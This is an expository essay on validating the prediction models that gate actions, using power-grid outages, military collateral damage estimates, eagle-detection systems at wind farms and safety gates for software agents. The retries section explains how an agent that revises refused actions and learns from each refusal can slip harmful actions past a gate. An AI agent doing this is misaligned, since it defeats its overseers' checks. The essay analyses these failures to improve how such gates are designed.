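# Validating the models that predict an action's side effects before an automated system may act

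## What a consequence model is and what it means to validate one

A consequence model is a method for predicting what an action will do, including its side effects, before anyone takes it. It may be a calculation on paper, a computer simulation or a neural network trained on past events. A side effect is any result that was not the aim, such as a farmer's well running dry because a mine next door pumps out groundwater. Armies, environmental regulators and the makers of software agents use such models to decide which actions to permit. Validating a model for a particular use means comparing its predictions with what then happens.

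### The parts of a gate

An everyday example is switching off a high-voltage line for a few days of maintenance. The power it carried will take other routes, and if one of those also fails, the rest may overload. The line's owner therefore needs permission from the grid operator, which in New York State is NYISO. Under NYISO's *Outage Scheduling Manual* (2019), the operator postpones or cancels the outage if, with the line off, a failure on the equipment it monitors would violate its reliability criteria. Otherwise it approves the request or agrees on another date with the owner.

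The inputs to this decision are a map of the network, a forecast of demand, and a list of the generators and lines that should be running. The consequence model is a load-flow calculation, which predicts how power would flow through the remaining lines, first as they are and then with one more piece of equipment missing. The threshold is the level of predicted harm above which the action is refused, set here by the limits in the reliability criteria. The gate is the rule and the people at NYISO who apply it and have the final say. The outcome is how power actually flows on the day.

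PJM (2025), which runs the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, warns in its manual to expect outcomes to differ from the results of its seasonal reliability study. The study assumes certain conditions, and actual conditions differ because lines and generators fail without warning, the weather is unseasonable, or the available power plants are not the ones in the simulation. These are errors in the inputs, so the prediction can be wrong even if the equations are perfect. One remedy is to shorten the horizon, meaning the time or number of steps ahead that the model predicts. Training slides from PJM (2022) show that an outage request is checked for conflicts when it is submitted, then studied again six months, one month, three days, two days and one day ahead.

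A load-flow calculation also has a scope, which is the kinds of effects its builders meant it to predict and the circumstances they meant it to cover. It predicts currents and voltages, not injuries to the maintenance crew, so a clean result is no evidence that the crew will be safe.

### Strikes, permits and software agents

Before a planned strike, US forces estimate what the weapon will do to civilians and civilian buildings near the target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the procedure, called collateral damage estimation. An analyst takes the weapon's hazard distance from a table, measures it outward from the target and looks for protected objects inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low", which supports the strike. Otherwise, the analyst does a more refined analysis with tighter restrictions on the use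 of the weapon. The last step is to estimate casualties, and if the figure is above the cutoff in the rules of engagement, the target goes through a separate approval process. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) cites a July 2024 edition, so details of the 2015 text may have changed.

Environmental impact assessment applies the same idea to projects such as dams, mines and roads. Specialists predict how a project will change the natural and social systems around it, and an authority reads the predictions before deciding whether to approve the project and on what conditions. EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, complains that the statements in assessment reports are often vague, ambiguous and unverifiable. A forecast that a road "may affect" a wetland, for example, cannot turn out wrong, so it can't be used to validate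 the method that produced it.

A software agent is a program that carries out a task by acting on a computer, for example by editing files, sending messages or making purchases. Some agents, or the guard programs around them, first predict what the computer will look like after a proposed action and block the action if the prediction contains a harm. The predictor is often a world model, a learned model that predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on the safety of such models, most of them about robots, vehicles and simulated environments. It warns that "an inaccurate future can make an unsafe action appear acceptable" and reports that few studies trace a prediction all the way to its real consequence.

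A person usually decides whether to approve a strike or a permit, but a program often decides whether a software agent may act. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that a commander weigh the estimate along with other factors, and that nobody treat its values as "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". A commander who knows that a market opens at noon can use that knowledge even if the estimate leaves it out. A program that compares one number with a limit can't use any other information unless a designer has supplied it. Human review is only a partial safeguard, though, because people can also trust a number too much. EIANZ finds that impact reports tend to leave out the uncertainty of their predictions, which makes the predictions look more certain than they are.

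### What each kind of model takes for granted

A physics-based simulator computes the result of an action from equations for the processes involved. Its assumptions are at least partly explicit, because an engineer can write down the conditions under which the equations hold. Its weak point is usually the input values. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) takes its main examples from groundwater. A simulation of an aquifer divides the rock into blocks that may be metres or kilometres wide, and each block needs a value for how easily water passes through it. Geologists typically measure that property on a much smaller scale and in a few places. They generally don't know how those measurements relate to the value for a whole block.

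A table-based procedure condenses earlier tests and simulations into values that a trained person can look up. The tables in the military method draw on weapons tests, combat observations and physics-based computer models. The method is quick, and two analysts with the same facts should get the same answer. It assumes that the case at hand resembles the conditions behind the table. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the base conditions as rolling terrain and soft soil, and warn that on flat open ground the hazard distance can be significantly greater than the published one. The user has to notice the difference, because the table gives a value even when its conditions don't hold.

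World models take their behaviour from data. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, the model first compresses the history $h_t$ of everything observed and done so far into an internal state, $z_t = e_\theta(h_t)$. Write $y_t$ for everything that follows if the agent now takes action $a_t$: the next internal state, the next observation, the reward, the safety cost, and a marker for events such as the end of the task. The model's prediction is then a probability distribution over $y_t$:

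$$p_\theta(y_t \mid z_t, a_t)$$ The symbol $\theta$ stands for the numbers that training has set. To look several steps ahead, the program feeds the predicted state back in as the new present, and errors can accumulate along the way.

The assumptions here are that the training data covered the relevant situations and that the model generalizes to new ones. Neither is stated in the model. Wang and colleagues add that the internal state $z_t$ is a summary, and whether it is adequate depends on the question. Two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that separates a safe action from an unsafe one. A model that learns only what its task requires may drop that variable. A model that generates realistic video has the opposite problem, because the picture can look right while the physics is wrong.

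### Verification, validation and calibration

The usual definitions are now fairly settled, at least among engineers. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), verification means checking that a model accurately matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation means determining how accurately the model represents the real world "from the perspective of the specific intended use". A third step, accreditation, officially certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Babuška and Oden (2006) argue in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions* that engineers can verify a model with high confidence, and that validation is the major bottleneck.

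Calibration has two meanings. Earth scientists use it for adjusting a model's inputs until its output fits the observations, which is better called tuning. Forecasters use it for agreement between predicted and observed amounts or probabilities. If a calibrated model gives each of a hundred actions a 10 percent chance of doing harm, about ten of them should turn out to be harmful. A gate depends on calibration in the forecasters' sense, because it compares the predicted figure with a limit. Tuning can make a model look calibrated when it isn't. Oreskes and colleagues describe a scheme, suggested by some hydrologists, that divides the data into two parts, one for tuning the model and one for checking it. The model typically fails the check and the modellers adjust it again, so the second part is also used for tuning.

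Engineers can also test one component of a model at a time. *Model Evaluation* (Parker, 2020) describes such a test for a model of the Rhine delta. Evaluators ran the model for past years and checked whether its water-distribution module put the levels of key lakes on the correct side of the thresholds at which significant damage begins. A component test can locate a fault, but it is weaker evidence about the whole model, since a large error in one part may be harmless if another part reliably compensates for it.

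An outcome audit compares predictions made before a decision with what happened afterward. It tests the whole process, including the inputs, but it requires predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and someone to go back and measure the outcomes. It also covers only the actions that the gate allowed, because a refused action has no outcome to compare. In a controlled comparison, experimenters run the same tasks with and without the prediction, or with two different models, and count the harms. This is the most direct way to learn whether a prediction improves decisions, but it usually requires a staged or simulated setting. An incident inquiry starts from a harm and works back to the estimate that preceded it. Inquiries reveal causes that nobody had thought to test for, but because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the model fails.

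Often the most important test of a model cannot be run. Parker gives the example of a model that predicts how radioactive material would spread from a particular reactor, which could be tested directly only if the reactor were breached. Scientists can check the model on other materials in other places, but if the test sites are flat and the reactor stands among hills, success there gives only weak support. Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between four levels of evidence, which concern the prediction itself, the plan a program chooses with it, the behaviour that follows, and sustained operation. Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. For example, a plan can appear to have no violations because the model omits the event that would have been one.

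### Whether anyone can validate a model of an open system

By the mid-1990s, researchers disagreed about what "validation" meant and whether it was possible. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that some authors considered validation essential, some considered it impossible, and some held that a test can only invalidate a model. The best-known statement of the view that validation is impossible is a 1994 paper by Oreskes and colleagues. It appeared while the US government was planning to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada and needed models to show that the site would be safe.

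They take "verify" to mean showing that something is true, which is possible only in a closed system, where every relevant fact is inside the formalism. Their example is the sentence "If it rains tomorrow, I will stay home and revise this paper." It rains, but the speaker is out because their mother has died. The sentence was an honest statement of intent, but it made no allowance for such an event. Models of natural systems are open in the same way. Their inputs are incomplete, they average over fine detail, and even the measurements that modellers check them against depend on further assumptions.

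A match between prediction and observations does not prove that a model is true. More than one model could have produced the same output, and two errors in a single model may cancel, often with no way to find out. Inferring the model's truth from the match is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If someone stays home whenever it rains, finding them at home does not prove that it is raining. A match does confirm a model in the sense of making it more probable, and this confirmation grows with the number and variety of the tests. Oreskes and colleagues accept the word "valid" for a generic computer code with no detectable flaws, but not for its results at a particular site. They expected the same limits to hold for many "biological, economic, and artificial intelligence models".

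The argument is hard to fault logically, but Oreskes and colleagues accept that no general empirical claim about nature can ever be certain, so it applies to a drug trial as much as to a groundwater model. It doesn't help a regulator tell a good model from a bad one, and the regulator has to allow or refuse either way. The evidence they cite in a footnote seems more damaging. Hydrologists had gone back to models that fitted past data well and compared their forecasts with later events. In a review of five such audits, none of the models had accurately predicted the future, either because the model's picture of the system was wrong or because conditions had changed. Five is a small number, and an inaccurate forecast can still fall on the right side of a limit, but these models had passed the tests of their day.

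Parker's paper, written twenty-five years later, responds to this one. Parker concedes that even trying to confirm a model is usually a mistake, because its users know from the start that some of its assumptions are false. People who believe that they have "confirmed the model" may also trust outputs that nobody has checked. Parker proposes testing a narrower hypothesis, that the model is adequate for a stated purpose. This means that, in a given type of use, the purpose is very likely to be achieved. The type of use includes who runs the model, by what method and in what circumstances.

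Parker illustrates this with a model of storm surge, the rise of the sea near a hurricane. In the example, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use the model to predict whether the water at certain places on the coast will pass a hazardous level within 48 hours. They work by their usual method, without power cuts and in a climate like today's. This is close to what a gate needs, since the forecast only has to be right about whether the water will pass that level. The resulting claim covers only this purpose, these users and these conditions. If the forecasters switch to a poorer source of starting data, a simplification in the model that used to be harmless may amplify the errors, so the old tests no longer show that the model is adequate.

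Climate scientists already work somewhat like this. The conference abstract *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes a group of new models that projected far more warming than earlier estimates did. Scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept using them for some other variables.

Oreskes and colleagues anticipated this reply. If a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with a regulation, they wrote, the question becomes whether the regulation is adequate. They also quote the hydrologist C. F. Tsang, who proposed that when nobody can predict a quantity accurately enough, one should change the performance criterion to something more plausible that is still acceptable, and they ask who decides what is acceptable. Parker similarly advises that if nobody can tell whether a model is adequate for one purpose,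 one should look for a related purpose that is easier to achieve, such as showing what is possible instead of what will happen. That advice is sensible for a scientist, but at a gate, a rule that refuses every action whose harm could exceed the limit will refuse many harmless ones.

A more recent objection comes from Wallis (2026), who argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that fitness for purpose can fail as a standard when the people who generate data are separate from the people who use them. The argument is about models of data and uses microbiome research as its example, so it applies to simulators only by analogy. Still, the same separation is common around gates. For example, specialists compile weapon tables, different analysts look up values in them, and neither group sets the casualty cutoff.

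The Department of Defense requires a written statement of a model's specific intended use, covering the class of problems, how the model will be applied and the kind of output. A named user or authority then accepts the model for that use. The record must include the model's version, assumptions, limitations and risks. It must also list or cite the acceptance criteria, but it does not have to justify them.

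## How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong permission

A gate makes a false permission when it allows an action whose real harm is above the limit, and a false refusal when it blocks an action whose real harm is within the limit. A wrong prediction doesn't always cause either. If the limit is 5 and the model predicts 2 for an action whose real harm is 4, the prediction is off by half, but the gate is still right to allow the action. How often errors lead to false permissions depends on factors that the model's accuracy doesn't measure, such as how common harm is.

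### When harm is rare

Suppose a software agent proposes 10,000 actions and 1 percent of them are harmful. The model flags 80 percent of the harmful actions (its recall) and mistakenly flags 5 percent of the harmless ones. The gate refuses every action the model flags.

| | Refused | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The gate decides correctly 9,485 times, an accuracy of 94.85 percent, whereas a gate that allowed everything would score 99 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because it counts both kinds of mistake equally and nearly all the actions are harmless. The gate does cut the share of harmful actions among those allowed from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. But 495 of its 575 refusals are false, about six for every correct one, and people who have to deal with these false refusals may be tempted to switch the gate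 off.

A wind farm in California had much the same problem. IdentiFlight is a camera system that detects flying objects, classifies them, and orders a turbine to stop if an eagle seems likely to hit it. Here the action is letting the turbine turn, the side effect is a dead eagle, and a stop order is a refusal. Duerr, Parsons and colleagues tested the system for a year at the Manzana wind project (*Effectiveness of an artificial intelligence-based system to curtail wind turbines*, 2023). The project's owner funded the study and took part in it. The system logged its stop orders but the turbines kept turning, and raptor biologists identified the targets from the images. The system correctly classified 77 percent of the eagle records and 85 percent of the non-eagle records. Non-eagle records outnumbered eagle records about thirteen to one, so it issued 5,439 stop orders for things that weren't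 eagles, mostly ravens, and 850 for eagles.

Duerr and colleagues' published counts give an overall accuracy of 84.6 percent, but labelling every record "not an eagle" would have scored 92.7 percent. More worrying, the share of eagle records that the system missed rose from 9 to 31 percent after an update added a neural network, even though accuracy rose from 85 to 94 percent. An operator who chose the version with the higher accuracy would have chosen the one that missed more of the eagle records. The comparison is imperfect because the two versions ran in different months, and because the system makes about one record a second, so one bird can account for many of them.

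### Retries and selection

The 80 percent recall in the worked example assumes that a refusal is final. Suppose instead that the agent may revise a refused action and submit it again, up to five versions in all. A harmful version slips through one time in five. If the model's errors on the five versions are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

Of the 100 harmful actions, about 67 now get through instead of 20. Retries are still attractive because they almost eliminate false refusals. The chance that the gate refuses a harmless action five times in a row is $0.05^5$, or about one in three million. A designer who hears only from users complaining about false refusals will conclude that retries have fixed the gate.

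The 67 percent figure rests on a strong assumption, that the model's errors on the five versions are independent. If the model misses either all five versions or none, the chance that a harmful one gets through stays at 20 percent. Rewordings of the same command are similar, so aimless rewording should give a chance between 20 and 67 percent. Some guardrails for software agents send refused actions back for revision, and an agent that learns from each refusal what to change can exceed 67 percent. To keep the overall chance at 20 percent over five independent tries, the model could miss only about 4.4 percent of harmful versions on each try.

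Selection can cause trouble even when nobody is trying to fool the gate. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. An option can have the best estimate because it is good or because the error in its estimate is favourable, and choosing the best estimate selects for both. In their example, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option is on average 0.85 worse than estimated.

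The same thing happens with harm, except that the lowest estimate is chosen. Say an agent has five options for doing a job, each of which would actually cause $10,000 of damage, and the predictions have independent, normal errors with a standard deviation of $2,000. The lowest of the five predictions will average about $7,700. If the gate's limit is $8,000, any given option has a 16 percent chance of passing, but the option with the lowest prediction has a 58 percent chance.

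The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options' true values are further apart, because the option that looks best is then more often the best one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction puts the expected disappointment at 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 when they are three units apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of an error in its simulation.

*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes how the same overvaluation arises when someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate passes a threshold, even if there are no other options to compare. A gate lets through harmful actions whose harm the model underestimates and blocks those whose harm it overestimates. The permitted actions will therefore tend to be worse than predicted.

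Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods, which in effect pull it toward what is typical for options of that kind. If most deletions of system files do serious damage, the adjustment should raise a prediction that one of them will do almost none. Done correctly, this makes the predictions calibrated in the forecasters' sense, so actions selected for their low predictions do no more damage on average than predicted. But the adjustment is correct only for the population of actions that supplied the data, and an agent that rewrites its proposals until one passes produces a different population. *CASEL* (2026) proposes a risk limit for agents that use software tools and warns of a related problem. Its guarantee covers the accepted actions as a whole, and a further selection from among them can concentrate the most harmful ones.

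A model that predicts accurately can still overrate a policy it was used to choose, because accuracy is an average over test cases and optimization favours the cases where the predictions are too optimistic. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) makes this point about models that are highly accurate on their training data. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) surveys papers that choose and evaluate a policy with the same estimated model, and finds that 25 of them, or 47 percent, argue that the evaluation is valid because the model predicts accurately. The sounder check is to evaluate the chosen policy on outcomes that the optimizer did not use.

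### Errors that add up over many steps

Many harms take several steps to occur, so the model has to predict a sequence. Suppose its one-step predictions are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the true chance of any event in the next step is within one percentage point of the predicted chance.

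Let $d_t$ be the total variation between the predicted and true distributions after $t$ steps. Applying the same rule of change to two distributions never drives them further apart, so the gap that already exists cannot grow by itself. The model's error on the new step adds at most $\varepsilon$:

$$d_{t+1} \le d_t + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad d_H \le H\varepsilon$$

If the state includes a marker for whether the harm has happened yet, this bound also limits the error in the predicted chance of harm within $H$ steps. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 20$, the limit is 20 percentage points. A gate that refuses any action with a predicted chance of harm above 5 percent would allow an action predicted at 2 percent, although the true chance could be as high as 22 percent under this bound. Even if the model predicts zero, the bound guarantees that the true chance is at most 5 percent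 only for up to five steps.

Adding up the per-step errors slightly overstates the problem. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) tracks the share of probability on which the model and reality still agree. Each step can remove at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that share, so at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$ remains after $H$ steps. The largest possible error in the example is then $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2 points.

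To show that their bound cannot be improved, they construct two worlds that are identical except that, in one of them, each step carries a small chance of entering a bad state with no way out. If the real world has this risk, at 1 percent per step, and the model leaves it out, the model predicts no harm over 20 steps when the true chance of harm is 18.2 percent. A tester who checked 100 single steps would have a 37 percent chance of never seeing the bad state.

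In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, the corresponding result is the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002. Let $V$ be the true total reward that a policy can expect, with rewards between 0 and 1 and each later step multiplied by a further factor $\gamma$, and let $\hat V$ be the model's figure. Then

$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

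where $\varepsilon_R$ is the largest error in the reward of one step and $\varepsilon_T$ is twice the $\varepsilon$ used above. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ works as a horizon. It is squared in the second term because a wrong turn at one step can affect the reward at every later step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an exact reward model and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the lemma allows an error of 99 when the largest possible total is 100, so it says almost nothing. Lobel and Parr's version allows about 50, which is better but still not much use to a gate. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from training models differently, since tighter analysis of the gap has little left to offer.

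The square matters for damage that can recur, such as when an agent leaks another record at every step. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the bound for a fixed number of steps. If each step can do up to one unit of damage, and the model's only error is up to 1 percent in predicting which state comes next, its predicted total over 20 steps can be off by up to 1.9 units.

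These are worst cases, and a model that cannot meet the bound may still be right. Zhu and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small one-step error can reverse the ranking of two actions, and that a model can be as wrong as possible about the next state and still give every policy its correct value. So validators have to compare the error with the margin by which an action passes. The simple bound also needs $\varepsilon$ to hold in every state that the actions can reach, whereas a test usually reports an average over recorded states. Zhu and colleagues' version needs only an average, but over the states that the policy actually visits, and a planner may visit states that the recordings don't include.

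### Effects and inputs that the model lacks

A good enough test could find the errors described so far. But a model doesn't predict effects outside its scope, and its test usually doesn't measure them either, because the same people decide what to predict and what to count as harm. Suppose the 80 percent recall in the worked example comes from a test on lost and damaged files, but in use, 30 of the 100 harmful actions cause a different kind of harm, such as sending a private document to the wrong person. The model catches 80 percent of the other 70, which is 56, so 44 harmful actions pass instead of 20. Repeating the test would still give 80 percent recall because it covers only lost and damaged files.

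The rule's scope also determines what counts as a mistake. At Manzana, 298 of the stop orders that Duerr and colleagues class as errors were for targets that entered the zone swept by the blades but weren't eagles. Some of those targets may have been balloons or planes, but if the rule had protected all birds, stopping for many of the others would have been correct.

Missing and stale inputs are a separate problem, because a model can correctly predict an action's effects in a situation that no longer exists. For example, an agent checks that a folder is empty, a colleague saves a file there, and the agent then deletes the folder. A test on stored examples will miss this problem if each example pairs an action with the state at the moment of acting.

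To trace such errors, Wang and colleagues divide the work of a system built around a world model into six stages. The system takes in data, works out the current state, predicts how an action would change that state (the dynamics), evaluates the predicted futures to pick a plan, controls the action, and uses feedback to correct what it does next. They were writing about learned world models, but the stages fit the eagle cameras well enough to illustrate them.

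The data can be bad. At Manzana, a failed seal left an oily film over the cameras for about four months, during which the system missed 35 percent of eagle records, its highest miss rate. The state is the system's estimate of what is in front of it, here a track that joins successive images of one bird, and some tracks contained two birds. The dynamics are the prediction itself, here the bird's path and its time to collision. Only 13 of the 850 stop orders for eagles concerned a bird that entered the blade zone.

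Evaluation applies a rule to the prediction. The rule required more than 89 percent confidence that the target was an eagle, and either a position close to the turbine or a predicted collision within 60 seconds. Control means stopping the turbine, which takes about 60 seconds at Manzana and as little as 20 at another site. A perfect prediction made 30 seconds before impact would save the eagle only at the faster site. Feedback covers what engineers change afterward. The neural network reduced false alarms from ravens, as intended, but it also led to more missed eagles.

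Wang and colleagues want investigators to identify the first thing that went wrong, since a collision can follow from a good prediction and a bad rule. They call an error "decision-critical" if it changes a decision that matters for safety, such as which plans are allowed or which one looks safest. They test for such errors by replacing a reference model with an altered one and checking whether any of these decisions change. Decision-critical errors are a better target than average accuracy, but the test needs a trustworthy reference model. If both models omit the same effect, their decisions will agree and the test won't reveal the omission.

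Published scores can also leave out periods when the inputs failed. Duerr and colleagues exclude 18 days in April 2019 when the system's clock was out of calibration, and 388 stop orders that had no image to check. These exclusions are reasonable for measuring how well the software classifies birds, but they make the scores incomplete as a test of the gate, because eagles could fly past on those days too.

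### Refused actions have no outcome

In the worked example, the operator can see the outcomes of the 9,425 permitted actions, 20 of which did harm, but the 575 refused actions have no outcomes. The operator would see the same results if only 20 actions had been harmful to begin with and the model had flagged 575 harmless ones at random. The operator therefore cannot tell from the outcomes whether the gate prevented 80 harms or none.

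In a related result, Zhu and colleagues prove that when an agent that relies on a world model does badly, its experience may not be enough to determine how much of the failure is due to the model and how much to the agent's decision rule. They construct a set of possible worlds that differ only in what untried actions would have done. The agent's experience is identical in all of them, but the model and the decision rule contribute different shares of the failure, so more experience of the same kind doesn't help separate the two.

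One solution is to let the refused actions go ahead and observe the results, as at Manzana. That was acceptable because the turbines would have been turning anyway. Duerr and colleagues point out that birds might behave differently around turbines that slow down, so these outcomes may differ somewhat from those that real stop orders would have produced. Where letting refused actions go ahead would be too dangerous, the alternative is a comparison group without the gate.

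McClure, Rolek and colleagues (2021), in *Eagle fatalities are reduced by automated curtailment of wind turbines*, tested IdentiFlight with real turbine stops at the Top of the World wind farm in Wyoming. They counted dead eagles before and after the system came into use, both there and at a wind farm 15 kilometres away that didn't have it. They used the second site to indicate how deaths would have changed without the system. After correction for carcasses that searchers miss, deaths fell by 63 percent at the first site and rose by 113 percent at the second. Relative to the comparison site, deaths fell by 82 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 75 to 89.

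That interval is very narrow for so few birds. *Reanalysis indicates little evidence of reduction in eagle mortality rate* (Huso and Dalthorp, 2023) puts the reduction at 50 percent, with an interval from an 89 percent reduction to a 159 percent increase. Huso and Dalthorp object that the original study compared a four-year average with a single year and ignored how much deaths vary from year to year. It also had only one treated site, and it assumed that whatever raised deaths at the neighbouring site would have raised them equally at Top of the World. Its data were missing 7 of 42 reported deaths.

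McClure and colleagues reply in *Reanalysis ignores pertinent data, includes inappropriate observations, and disregards realities* (2023) that the seven carcasses did not meet the study's criteria because they lay outside the search areas or were found by chance. Their more serious objection is that the reanalysis ignores the comparison site. They write that Huso and Dalthorp's own method supports the system when it includes that site and uses the original date dividing "before" from "after".

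By then the team had published a revised analysis, *Confirmation that eagle fatalities can be reduced by automated curtailment* (2022). It leaves out the year of installation, compares 66 identical turbines at each site, and estimates the underlying death rate instead of the number of deaths. The estimated reduction is 85 percent, with an interval of 12 to 100 percent. In it, McClure and colleagues acknowledge that their first intervals were too narrow.

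The revised figure rests on very few eagle carcasses. At the treated site, searchers found 18 in the four years before treatment and 2 in the roughly sixteen months after. At the comparison site, they found 7 and 4 in the same periods. The estimated death rate at the comparison site roughly doubled, from 1.84 to 3.92 eagles a year, so the calculation assumes that deaths at the treated site would also have doubled without treatment. If the comparison site's rate had not changed, the estimated reduction would be about 66 percent. Searches at the comparison site were also less frequent in the later period, and stopped from August to October 2020.

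The system probably saved eagles at this site, but the data leave the number very uncertain. McClure and colleagues estimate a 0.97 probability that deaths fell relative to the comparison site, assuming nothing else changed differently between the two sites. They acknowledge that a shift in prey or in the eagles' habits could have had the same effect. Huso and Dalthorp agree that automatic shutdown has "obvious potential" and ask for several more years of data from several locations.

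More years of the same trial would still test the whole gate and not the prediction inside it, because stopping turbines at random would also save some eagles, though it would lose power. Judging the prediction requires knowing how many stops were unnecessary, and McClure and colleagues have no count of stops for other birds during the trial. In an earlier study they cite, only 29.5 percent of the birds that were classified as eagles and came within 150 metres of a turbine entered the blade zone.

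## The US military's collateral damage estimate

The US military often has nobody on the ground to count dead civilians after an air strike, so its collateral damage estimates are much harder to check than predictions of eagle deaths at the wind farms, where searchers could count the dead birds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 instruction on the estimation method and its 2015 revision are public. The next edition is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily.

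### Five questions and five levels

Before any attack, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want answers to five questions. Has someone positively identified the target? Are there civilians, protected buildings or hazards such as chemical stores within the area the weapon would affect? Could a different weapon, or the same one used differently, spare them and still accomplish the mission? If not, how many civilian casualties will there be? Would that harm be excessive compared with the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander have to decide?

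An analyst works through up to five levels of analysis, each with its own hazard distances. The analyst draws the distance around the aim point or the target's outline to mark a hazard area. If the area contains nothing to protect, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can usually stop. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where stricter conditions on the weapon tend to shrink the area.

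| Level | Weapon the analyst assumes | Limit at the edge of the hazard area |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | Under 10 percent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in the open |
| 2 | Any precision-guided weapon | Same as Level 1 |
| 3 | A particular warhead and fuze | Same as Level 1 |
| 4 | A particular warhead, usually exploding underground or inside the target | Under 1 percent structural damage from the blast |
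| 5 | The weapon chosen at Level 3 or 4 | None; the analyst estimates casualties |

The hazard distances include a margin for error. Let $C$ be the radius around the aim point within which 90 percent of weapons should land, and $T$ the radius within which the target's true position lies 90 percent of the time. The combined error is $\sqrt{C^2 + T^2}$, so radii of 6 and 8 metres would give 10 metres. Each distance in the tables combines this error with the reach of the weapon's effects and is rounded up.

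People can still be hurt when the estimate is "low". At the first three levels, a person just outside the hazard area could have a nearly 10 percent chance of a serious wound. With ten people there, the expected number of serious wounds could be close to one, and the analyst would still report "low" without producing a casualty figure. The real chance should usually be smaller because of the margin for error.

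Level 4 assumes that civilians are indoors because, according to the Joint Chiefs, nobody can accurately predict how many passers-by there will be or where they will be. But at Level 5, the analyst has to count crowds that intelligence could predict, such as people at a soccer game.

Moving up the levels resembles the retries discussed earlier, since planners change the weapon until the estimate passes. The changes do reduce the harm, because a bomb that explodes underground scatters fewer fragments. But if families are living in a building that everyone believes is purely military, every version of the plan contains that mistake, because only the weapon changes.

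### How the analyst estimates casualties

An analyst estimates casualties when the first four levels can't produce a "low". Some targets need a casualty figure whatever the distances, including those that civilians also use, those with human shields, and those that could release a toxic cloud or a flood. For each affected building or open space, the calculation is

$$\text{casualties} = \frac{\text{affected area in square feet}}{1{,}000} \times \text{people per 1,000 square feet} \times \text{casualty factor}$$

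The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For a building, it is 1 if any part of it lies in the inner half of the hazard distance, and 0.25 if it reaches only into the outer half. The analyst adds up the results separately for day, night and special events, and rounds up.

In an invented example, an apartment building has two floors, each 60 by 50 feet, and a quarter of its floor space, 1,500 square feet, lies in the hazard area. Suppose the table gives 10 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 2 by day. If the building reaches only the outer half of the hazard area, the estimate is 3.75 casualties at night, rounded up to 4, and 0.75 by day, rounded up to 1. If a corner reaches into the inner half, the estimate for the same 1,500 square feet rises to 15 at night and 3 by day. With a limit of 5 casualties, the strike would in that case be restricted to "day attack only".

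The estimate depends heavily on the number of people assumed to be present. If the building in the outer half actually holds 20 people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate should have been 8, and a strike that should have gone to a higher commander would go ahead on an estimate of 4.

The densities come from regional tables, which list how many people to expect in each type of building. Analysts who have watched a place recently can use what they saw instead. The Joint Chiefs admit there is no precise way to predict who will be there, and they forbid analysts to present the result as a precise "casualty count". Marc Garlasco, who worked on targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that the planners in 2003 used historical census figures. He was sure the data were very old and had biased the models.

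### Known gaps

The method leaves out several causes of civilian harm. It assumes that weapons work as designed, and it doesn't count people whose presence nobody could predict with reasonable certainty, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Tank cannon, machine guns and small rockets fired straight at a target need no estimate. Even for bombs, the tables omit the debris thrown by a blast. The Joint Chiefs write that nobody has characterized this debris, although troops have seen it do significant harm to civilians.

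Between 2009 and 2015, the Joint Chiefs of Staff expanded the list of exclusions to include secondary explosions, which happen when a strike sets off ammunition or fuel at the target. Their reason was that nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage these explosions cause. The warning is useful to a commander who reads it, but the casualty figure stays the same whether or not the building may contain explosives.

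The most important gap is that the calculation assumes the target has been correctly identified. Both versions contain a note that, according to reports from operations, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. In 2015, the Joint Chiefs reworded the first of the five questions to make clear that identification isn't primarily the analyst's job, and that the analyst only confirms somebody has done it. This division of labour is sensible, but it means that even a flawless estimate can't prevent incidents caused by misidentification.

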